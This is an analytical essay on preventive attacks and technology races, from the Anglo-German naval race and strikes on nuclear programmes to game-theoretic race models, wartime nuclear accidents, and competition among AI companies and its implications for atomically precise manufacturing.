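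In 1904 Britain had by far the largest navy in the world and imported much of its food by sea. Its leaders feared that Germany, which had been building battleships quickly since 1898, would one day be able to challenge it in the North Sea. Admiral Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the navy, proposed to King Edward VII that Britain should "Copenhagen" the German fleet, meaning destroy it in port without warning. The term referred to 1807, when Britain attacked neutral Denmark and carried off its warships. The King replied that Fisher must be mad, but Fisher suggested it again in 1908.

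HMS Dreadnought, which Britain completed in 1906, made the German threat more serious in one respect, because the dozens of older ships that gave Britain its lead now counted for much less. Dreadnought had ten heavy guns where older battleships usually had four, and her turbine engines made her faster. Germany only had to keep up in dreadnoughts, and both countries were starting from almost nothing.

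Britain responded by outbuilding Germany. In 1909, after reports that German yards were secretly speeding up, the government agreed to build eight new dreadnoughts instead of the four it had first planned. It never adopted Fisher's plan to attack first. Britain had the money to respond, and it had the time because a battleship took two or three years to build in yards that foreigners could watch. An unprovoked attack would also have started a war with the strongest army in Europe, and Britain might have had to fight without allies.

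By August 1914 Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 17, and Germany had shifted its priority back to the army. Fisher's talk of attacking the German fleet still did some harm. German planners already expected a "danger zone" of several years in which Britain might strike before their fleet was strong enough, and in early 1907 a rumour that Fisher was coming caused a panic in the port of Kiel.

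Fear of decline probably contributed to the outbreak of war in 1914, though the war did not start over ships. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, expected Russia to complete a large rearmament by about 1917 and thought Germany should fight before then. Historians disagree about how far this fear drove Germany's decisions that July. Even so, the case is a good reason not to conclude from the naval race that great powers will always accept being overtaken.

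### The American nuclear monopoly

After 1945 American leaders feared that the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb and eventually be able to destroy American cities. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, argued soon after the war that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make such weapons before it became a threat. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly said the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace. General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could break up Russia's atomic bases in a week. In 1954 a group advising the Joint Chiefs of Staff raised the possibility of provoking a war before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs.

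President Truman's government disowned Matthews's speech, and the air force suspended Anderson. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the cost of staying armed indefinitely became unbearable, the country might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. Powell's theory describes the same temptation, to fight once instead of guarding against a rival forever. But around the end of 1954 Eisenhower's government ruled out preventive war as a matter of policy.

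In the late 1940s the United States could not have quickly won a preventive war against the Soviet Union. It had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In 1949 a military committee judged that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people without making the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops could also have overrun western Europe during the war. American leaders also thought they had more time before the Soviet Union built a bomb. The CIA's best guess for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

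Moral objections also mattered, but they are hard to separate from the military ones when the military case for attacking was so weak. NSC-68, a 1950 strategy paper by Truman's advisers, argued that an attack would probably not bring victory and that many Americans would find it repugnant. The American refusal to attack in 1954 is better evidence of restraint, because an attack then would have done overwhelming damage. The United States had about 1,700 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union perhaps 150, although western Europe and possibly some American cities would have suffered in return. The Soviet Union later built a larger arsenal than the American one, and the two countries never went to war with each other.

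### China's bomb in 1964 and 1969

President Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would behave more aggressively. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Kennedy's options included attacking Chinese nuclear plants with tactical nuclear weapons and sending saboteurs from Taiwan. In July 1963 he had an envoy ask whether the Soviet Union would help stop China's programme, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest.

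President Johnson and his advisers decided in September 1964 not to make an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear sites, and China tested its first bomb a month later. A State Department study had argued that spring that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of attacking, because the United States could still destroy China. The study also rightly questioned whether American intelligence had found all the important sites. Analysts expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium from a different plant, so bombing the suspected plutonium reactor would not have prevented the test. China had no missile that could reach most of the United States until about 1981, and by then the two governments were on good terms.

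In 1969 the Soviet Union threatened China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border that March, and Soviet leaders feared a hostile neighbour that now had hydrogen bombs and was working on longer-range missiles. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked Chinese nuclear sites. The Nixon administration made clear that it would disapprove.

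The Soviet Union did not attack, partly because the United States disapproved and partly because it faced the prospect of a long war with a huge country that might still have had a few bombs afterwards. Fuhrmann believes Soviet leaders seriously considered a strike, while other historians suspect they were mainly trying to frighten China into negotiating. If so, the threat worked in the short term, since border talks opened in October. But it also helped push China towards the United States, which harmed Moscow far more than a small Chinese arsenal did.

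### Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria

Israel feared that Iraq would use Osirak, a research reactor that France was building near Baghdad, to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq had fought against Israel in 1948 and 1973, and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that an Iraqi bomb would lead to another Holocaust. Fuhrmann reports that Israel had asked Iran as early as 1977 about a joint attack on Iraq's nuclear sites. Iran refused, but after Iraq invaded, Iran bombed Osirak in September 1980 and did only minor damage.

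Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq's nuclear programme depended heavily on this one site, and Iraq was too busy fighting Iran to retaliate. Israel wanted to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material. The UN Security Council condemned the raid, with American support, and France did not rebuild the reactor.

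Many American officials later credited the raid with keeping the bomb from Saddam Hussein, and Dick Cheney, the defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making that war easier. Newer Iraqi evidence points to a more mixed result. *Revisiting Osirak* concludes that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower, more difficult technical route, but also set off a new, secret weapons programme. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Because the attack may have delayed a programme that it also helped to create, it is hard to say how many years it gained.

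North Korea was secretly helping Syria build a reactor at al-Kibar that could produce plutonium for weapons. In 2007 the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy, but he worried that bombing a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". American intelligence was confident that the building was a reactor but had found no plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel, so it was much less sure that Syria had a weapons programme.

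Israel bombed the reactor that September. It again needed to destroy only one building. It kept quiet afterwards, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Few governments objected. Syria bulldozed the site, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and nobody has found evidence that it tried again. Of all the attacks on nuclear programmes, this is the one most likely to have ended a programme, although the civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding very difficult anyway.

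### Iran since June 2025

Israel and the United States feared that Iran could quickly turn its enriched uranium into weapons. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. That was enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further. Both governments had considered an attack for well over a decade, but until then they had relied on sanctions, negotiation and sabotage.

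Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. The United States joined in nine days later, dropping heavy bombs, which Israel did not have, on the deeply buried plant at Fordow. The fighting lasted 12 days. On 28 February 2026 the two countries attacked again and started a much bigger war, in which the opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Trump's aims this time went beyond the nuclear programme and included destroying Iran's ballistic missile capabilities, according to *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026).

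Iranian retaliation had become less frightening by 2025. In 2024 Israel and Iran attacked each other directly for the first time, and Israel badly weakened Iran's air defences and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah. But Iran could still do considerable harm. In 2026 it struck targets in the Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping, a danger Fuhrmann had pointed out years earlier.

Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April 2026, and in June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum in which Iran repeated its promise never to build nuclear weapons and the United States agreed to lift sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), the truce broke down about two weeks after its announcement, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. ABC News'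 *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that in early December talks were stalled, an American naval blockade was in force, and the two sides were still exchanging strikes.

Estimates of the damage to Iran's nuclear programme vary widely. After the 2025 attacks, an early American intelligence report put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later put it at up to two years. Ben-Yishai (2026), in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, estimates that the programme is now three to five years behind. This may be right about the industry Iran had built, since the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). But Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites, and the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has not been able to account for the highly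 enriched uranium for a year and a half.

Iran may also have a fourth enrichment plant. It declared one at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the IAEA says it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. If Iran has kept both the uranium and a working plant, even a small one, the remaining delay could be much shorter than three years.

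The attacks have not clearly reduced Iran's interest in a bomb. American intelligence agencies believe that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, wants one more than his father did, according to a New York Times story summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*. If they are right, Iran would be repeating the experience of Iraq, whose interest in a bomb grew after it was attacked in 1981. *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran's Nuclear Program* (Jakes, 2026) reports a common view among officials and experts that the war may have slowed the programme but has not stopped it.

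### How often governments considered an attack

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began a systematic study of such attacks after the raid on Syria. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They used statistics to look for what these cases had in common.

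A country was more likely to attack another's programme, or seriously consider it, if the two had already fought each other, if the country with the programme was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies were far apart. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. Another team later reran the calculation with Fuhrmann and Kreps's own data and got the same result for previous fighting, which confirms the arithmetic but not the choice of cases.

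Most of the attacks on nuclear programmes took place during wars that had started for other reasons. Fuhrmann's survey lists more than a dozen occasions since 1941, beginning with British and Norwegian raids on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway. Up to 2012, only Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria had taken place in peacetime. The survey also lists seven pairs of countries in which one seriously considered attacking the other's programme in peacetime but did not. Roughly two in nine peacetime plans therefore went ahead. The true share may be lower, since governments do not publicise plans they have dropped.

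| Situation of the target | Attacked | Considered but spared |
|---|---|---|
| At peace, without nuclear weapons | Iraq 1981, Syria 2007, Iran 2025 and 2026 | China 1963–64, Israel 1967, South Africa in the 1970s, India and Pakistan in the 1980s, North Korea 1991 and 1994 |
| In a wider war or its aftermath, without nuclear weapons | German-held Norway 1942–44, Iraq 1980 and 1991–98, Iran 1984–88 | |
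| Armed with nuclear weapons | Israel 1991, by Iraqi missiles that missed | Soviet Union in the 1950s, China 1969 |

The peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks were less effective, because bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. In 1991, American aircraft did not attack some Iraqi facilities because the United States did not know they existed.

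Events in Iran have since tested the study's findings. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), by the same authors, judged an attack less likely than the news suggested, mainly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought a war with Iran. The attack came thirteen years later, only after Israel and Iran had exchanged missiles. The paper also warned that Iran had spread out its facilities, might have hidden some, and had the skilled people to rebuild. The missing uranium and the unlocated plant at Isfahan suggest that its doubts about how much bombing could achieve were justified.

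The attacks on Iran may also be part of a trend. Horschig, in *Turning a Blind Eye*, counted preventive attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2023 and found that such attacks had become more common even before these wars.

### Cuba and the pressure to shoot first

In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both sides already had nuclear weapons, so the danger was pre-emption as well as prevention. American leaders feared Soviet missiles in Cuba that could hit Washington within minutes. The Joint Chiefs thought the missiles would seriously affect the balance of power, but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought they would hardly change it because the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons. Much of the pressure to act came from Kennedy's public warnings and from fear of looking weak.

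Kennedy considered an air strike, an invasion and a naval blockade, and chose the blockade. The air force could not promise to destroy more than about 90 per cent of the missiles it had found in Cuba, and any that remained might be fired. His brother Robert, the attorney general, compared a surprise air strike to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Both objections were reasons to prefer the blockade, which gave Khrushchev time to back down.

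American leaders did not know about some of the worst dangers. Soviet forces in Cuba had about a hundred short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against American troops landing on the beaches. On 27 October Soviet officers shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission. American destroyers dropped small warning charges on a submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo, and its captain may have come close to using it. Fidel Castro appalled Khrushchev by urging him to strike first with nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded.

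The next day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Within a year the two governments had set up a hotline. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) describes their later turn to limiting arms as a model for AI.

The Cuban missile crisis supports Fearon's view that a planned first strike between nuclear powers is less likely than a war that grows out of a confrontation. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted to use nuclear weapons, but several people below them could have done so. Kennedy had almost two weeks, including six days in secret, to argue with his advisers and change his mind. In a nanofactory race with a three-day doubling time, a rival could multiply its machinery about twentyfold over the same period.

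### Who was attacked and who was spared

The clearest pattern is that states avoid attacking the nuclear programme of a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The only planned attack of this kind was in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's reactor at Dimona and missed. The threat of non-nuclear retaliation has been a weaker deterrent. Iran had thousands of missiles and could close one of the world's most important shipping lanes, yet Israel and the United States attacked it twice.

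The risk of conventional retaliation has still mattered in some cases, despite Fuhrmann and Kreps's general result. Fuhrmann writes that American officials refrained from bombing China and North Korea partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe. In 1994 North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul, and the crisis ended in a deal. The two findings may be compatible, because a government can seriously consider an attack despite the risk of retaliation and then decide against it because of that risk. A study that counts serious consideration as an outcome, whether or not an attack follows, will partly miss this effect.

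A large difference in strength also seems to encourage attack. *Unfair Fights* finds that preventive conflict is more likely when the rising state starts out much weaker, and that the risk is not especially high when a rising state draws level with its rival. Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria and Britain's restraint towards Germany fit this finding. If it also holds for atomically precise manufacturing, a small country with a promising laboratory has more reason to fear an attack than China or the United States does.

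Governments have responded to doubtful intelligence both by holding back and by attacking. Doubt made an attack on China look unreliable in 1964 and an air strike on Cuba look dangerous. But Israel bombed Syria although American analysts were unsure that Syria had a weapons programme, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons that did not exist. Governments seem to treat doubt as a reason to wait if they think they could tolerate the rival having the weapon, and otherwise as a reason to act.

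Would-be attackers have often asked another country for help and been turned down. The Soviet Union refused to join the United States against China in 1963, and the United States refused to join the Soviet Union against China in 1969 and South Africa in the 1970s. None of those attacks took place. India hoped to work with Israel against Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, and Indira Gandhi approved an attack, but her government called it off at the last minute. Israel attacked alone in 1981 and 2007, each time against a single, lightly protected target, but it needed American bombers to hit Fordow.

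Moral and legal objections are the hardest to weigh because leaders usually raised them along with practical ones. Indian officials worried about foreign condemnation, but Pakistan might also have retaliated. Bush worried about blowback, but the evidence against Syria was also incomplete. Robert Kennedy's argument in 1962 probably helped change minds, though perhaps partly because the air force could not guarantee success. The attacks on Iran suggest that such objections have little influence when leaders think they can win with few losses.

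An attack is most effective early, while a programme still depends on one or two sites, but the threat is then furthest away and the attack is hardest to justify legally. Waiting for better evidence gives the target time to spread the programme across more sites.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A nuclear weapons programme usually takes years and leaves traces. American officials discussed China's programme for nearly two years before its first test. Research on a nanofactory would be much harder to detect, so a government could know too little to justify an attack for years, then have only a short time when an attack might still help.

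A nuclear bomb also can't be used to make more bombs. The American stockpile grew about nineteenfold in three years, from nine bombs in mid-1946 to about 170 in mid-1949. Machines that doubled in number every three days could grow as much in under two weeks, if they had enough energy. The United States held back in the late 1940s in large part because it had too few bombs to win a war. The owner of the first nanofactory might not be short of weapons for long, so the peaceful end of the nuclear monopoly is only weak evidence that the owner would hold back.

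Because arsenals grew slowly, states could also more easily tolerate a rival's first weapon. The United States could accept a Chinese test in 1964 because China would need many years to build missiles that could threaten American cities. A first nanofactory might be equally harmless on the day it started working, but its owner could have a large industry within months.

The attacks on Iran show how hard it is to destroy something small. Inspectors had measured Iran's highly enriched uranium before the war, and its containers would fit in the boots of about ten cars. After two bombing campaigns, nobody outside Iran knows for certain where all of it is. A desktop nanofactory would be at least as easy to hide, and its owner could use it immediately. By contrast, the uranium needs further enrichment and a bomb design before it is a weapon, and each step gives an enemy another chance to interfere.

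Civilian uses might not protect nanofactories from attack. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor under international safeguards, and Iraq bombed an unfinished Iranian power station at Bushehr. But Israel could end Iraq's route to plutonium by destroying one building, whereas once nanofactories were making a country's houses, medicines and machinery, an attacker would have to destroy most of its economy. A limited strike would make sense only before the technology had spread, when it might still be unclear which of several countries was closest to success.

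Nuclear weapons explain much of the restraint in these cases. The United States tolerated a Soviet and then a Chinese bomb because it could still destroy either country in return. The fear about atomically precise manufacturing is that it might let a rival take that ability away. Leaders would probably tolerate a rival's nanofactory, as they did its bomb, unless they believed this. In that case, Moltke's fear of Russia in 1914 would be a closer precedent than Johnson's patience with China.

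## Whether racing makes states neglect safety

Britain outbuilt the German fleet instead of attacking it, and the United States responded to the first Soviet atomic bomb with a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Even without a war, a race can lead to a disaster that harms everyone if a state, even a trustworthy one, skips precautions to win.

### A model of the trade-off

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI, but thought the model would fit any technology that gives a large advantage to whoever has it first. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the technology. The winner causes a disaster with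 probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The higher the maximum skill, µ, the more skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 1, the least capable team can match the most capable by dropping every precaution while the most capable keeps all of its own. If µ is 10, dropping every precaution makes up for only a tenth of the range in skill.

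Suppose two teams have µ and e both equal to 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both choose the same safety level, s, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth s more to it than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.01 × s. But it would have won half the time anyway, and its project is now one percentage point more likely to end in disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and loss are equal when s is 0.5. The race therefore ends in disaster half the time, and each team can expect a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had taken every precaution.

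These choices depend on what teams know about each other's capability. If everyone's capability is public and e is 1, a team that is behind has nothing to lose and will drop all its precautions. A leader with a capability of 0.9 and a rival at 0.7 can then keep its lead only with a safety level of 0.2 or less, which means at least an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If the rival is at 0.2, the leader's safety level can be as high as 0.7. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are fairly careful and weak ones gamble. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to four races.

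| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0 | 33 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0 | 56 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |

Lowering enmity never makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a reckless weak team is then less likely to beat several others. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that might be far ahead or far behind has little reason to think a small cut in safety will decide the race, whereas two teams that know they are close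 have good reason to think so. When enmity is low, it can still be safer for all teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own, as the third race shows.

The model simplifies a great deal by assuming that the highest score always wins, that each team chooses its precautions only once, and that everyone knows exactly how dangerous each choice is. Later models relax the first two assumptions and produce different results about who takes the most risk.

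### Luck, and the choice to wait

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race. The higher its "decisiveness" parameter, m, the more reliably the state with the better score wins. If two states are level and one lowers its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to only 52.5 per cent when m is 1, but to 88 per cent when m is 20. States are therefore usually more reckless in decisive races.

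Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. With public knowledge, a hopeless laggard learns that it should give up, which makes the race safer, but close rivals learn that they are close, which makes it more dangerous. In one example with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast roughly when it would have a bomb, and it was spending heavily in secret.

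The historical examples are better evidence that states hurried than that they neglected safety. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed it was far behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles. It learned of its mistake in 1961, when it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 it had built more than 1,000. Ignorance of the rival's progress clearly sped up the race, but the size of the arsenal doesn't show that its builders skipped safety checks.

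*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models states that learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. In a simplified version of the laggard's choice, a win is worth 0, a defeat −e and a disaster −1, and the leader will win safely if the laggard does nothing. If deploying now gives the laggard a 40 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, it does better by deploying whenever e is above 0.2. If its chance of winning is only 1 per cent and the risk of disaster is the same, e has to be above about 0.91.

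A fairly capable laggard that hates the leader can therefore be more dangerous than a rival that has drawn level, because a rival that has caught up knows enough to get the same performance from a safer design. In the other two models, a close race is the most dangerous when capabilities are public, because teams cannot wait and learn, and can always go faster by giving up more safety. In all three models, a laggard with almost no chance of winning is fairly harmless if it knows its position and does not hate the leader too much.

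Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can make disaster more likely. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, rivals avoid the most powerful version of the technology when its risk of disaster is above about 20 per cent. If engineers reduce that risk to just under 17 per cent, both sides use it at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster goes up. Further safety improvements bring the overall chance back down.

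There is a little experimental evidence about how competitors behave when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people playing a race game in pairs. In each round, a player could advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, and unsafe moves added to the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Players who fell behind tended to choose the unsafe move more often, and those who were ahead tended to choose it less often. The opponent's behaviour had the strongest influence, with players tending to take risks after their opponent had done so.

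These findings are tentative. The experimenters had planned to test whether a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between maximums of 60 and 90 per cent. They examined the effect of race position only afterwards, and it was statistically significant in one of their two fullest analyses but not the other. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the game did not test whether people would endanger everyone else to win.

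### Accidents in real races

The clearest example of haste compromising safety is Hanford, the American plant that made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. Used reactor fuel contains iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland and loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Storing the fuel for an extra 40 days before dissolving it would have cut the release by a factor of 32. In 1945 the operators did not wait, and the plant released roughly half a million curies of iodine-131 into the air, compared with about 15 curies in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station. Hanford's releases fell sharply after the war, when the operators stored the fuel for longer.

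The Soviet Union was in just as much of a hurry to end the American monopoly. Its plutonium plant at Mayak, in the Urals, poured about 76 million cubic metres of radioactive waste into the Techa river between 1949 and 1956, and villagers downstream drank the water. Around 1950, workers in the worst parts of the plant received an average of about one sievert of radiation a year, about fifty times today's usual limit. Managers knew that radiation was harmful, so this was largely a choice to put output first.

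Britain wanted a hydrogen bomb before a test ban could stop it. Managers at Windscale, in north-west England, trimmed metal from the fuel cartridges to increase their reactors' output. In October 1957 one reactor caught fire and burned for about three days, causing about 240 cancers by a later estimate. Haste was only part of the cause. The operators were heating the reactor to release energy stored in its graphite, a process they did not fully understand, and they had too few thermometers in the right places. The programme did take some precautions. Sir John Cockcroft, a senior physicist, had insisted on expensive chimney filters, which caught much of the radioactive dust.

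Other accidents happened when there was much less reason to hurry. Six days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian dropped a metal brick onto a plutonium core at Los Alamos while working alone at night, against the rules. Nine months later, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold apart two halves of a metal shell around the same core when the screwdriver slipped. Both men died of radiation poisoning. The wartime rush may still have contributed by teaching people bad habits.

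Secrecy and weak oversight matter most in the Soviet cases. In September 1957 the cooling failed on a tank of radioactive waste at Mayak, the warning instruments malfunctioned, and the tank exploded. The authorities evacuated more than 10,000 people over the next two years but did not publicly admit the accident until 1989. At Sverdlovsk in April 1979, a military laboratory released anthrax spores over part of the city, and at least 66 people died. According to a former senior official in the programme, workers had removed a clogged filter, and the next shift started the machinery without knowing it was missing. The government blamed tainted meat, which made it harder for doctors to know what they were treating.

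The Sverdlovsk accident is weak evidence that a close race causes accidents, because the United States had given up its biological weapons ten years earlier. Some Soviet scientists still believed they were competing. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists cited the danger of the United States catching up as a reason to put performance before safety. But the programme also broke a treaty the Soviet Union had signed, so it had to be hidden from outsiders who might have insisted on better precautions. Chernobyl shows that secrecy could do great harm even without a race. It was a civilian power station, and officials had not properly warned its operators about a known flaw in the control rods.

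A race still contributes indirectly, because fear of a rival is one of the main reasons for secrecy. The number of accidents that racing adds is much harder to estimate. Even American laboratories with strict controls have about one accidental infection for every 100 person-years of work on dangerous germs, according to research cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Stafford and colleagues mention more than 15,000 deaths in American military flying accidents within the United States during the Second World War, when the country was rapidly changing its aircraft. But the country was also training nearly 200,000 new pilots, many of whom would have crashed in the older planes too.

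### AI companies under competition

AI companies are racing now, so we can observe how competition affects their precautions, but they differ from states in several ways. They compete mainly for customers and investors, their employees often move to rivals, and the American government could impose one rule on all the companies in its territory. Their leaders also seem to mind one another's success less than hostile governments would. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

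Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and model the problem as a race between two firms. The firms increase a shared risk of disaster as they advance, and at some point each would prefer to stop if the other did. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond that point. If each finds out slowly enough, both may continue until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped would lose ground long before its rival noticed and stopped too. Enough distrust has the same effect, since neither firm will stop if it expects its rival never to stop.

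Anthropic's record in 2026 partly fits this picture. In February it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. In July 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing intense competitive pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

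Anthropic's delay shows that a company can slow down without waiting for its rivals, at least for a few weeks. It probably did little to slow AI, and Anthropic's other research continued in the meantime. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

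Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much such a wait would delay superintelligence, but it uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so its figures are not an independent check on Lifland's.

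| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
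| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |

A limit on research that applies to every company might reduce the danger far more than one that a single company adopts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit they take 69 months, and the chance is about 4 per cent. If only one company adopts the limit, its rivals slow down less than they would under a common limit, and much of the benefit is lost. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the model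 illustrates how competition could matter but does not measure the danger.

Knowing that a rival is close can make a team reckless, but Gan argues that sharing discoveries can reduce this danger. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Real companies publish late and keep some of their work secret, so they would get only part of this benefit.

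### Which accidents matter for atomically precise manufacturing

The best-known accident scenario is a runaway replicator. In 1986 Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. He later thought this was a poor guide to the main danger. In a 2004 paper quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he and Phoenix argued that nanofactories could be "inherently safe" because they would not need to move around, live off natural resources or mutate. They thought people could build runaway machines, but only with great difficulty and for little reward. They wanted governments to ban anything resembling a dangerous self-copying machine, but were more concerned about weapons and arms races.

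The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology gave a more detailed reason. A tiny runaway replicator would have to move through the environment, protect itself from chemicals and sunlight, carry a complete set of instructions, digest whatever it found, and build copies of itself. The small tools in a nanofactory could do only the last of these, and would stop working if removed. The Center concluded that developing the technology posed "absolutely no risk" of accidentally creating such a replicator. That is too confident about machines nobody has built, but the basic argument is strong, because a factory that depends on purified feedstock and outside power cannot easily turn into a machine that feeds on plants.

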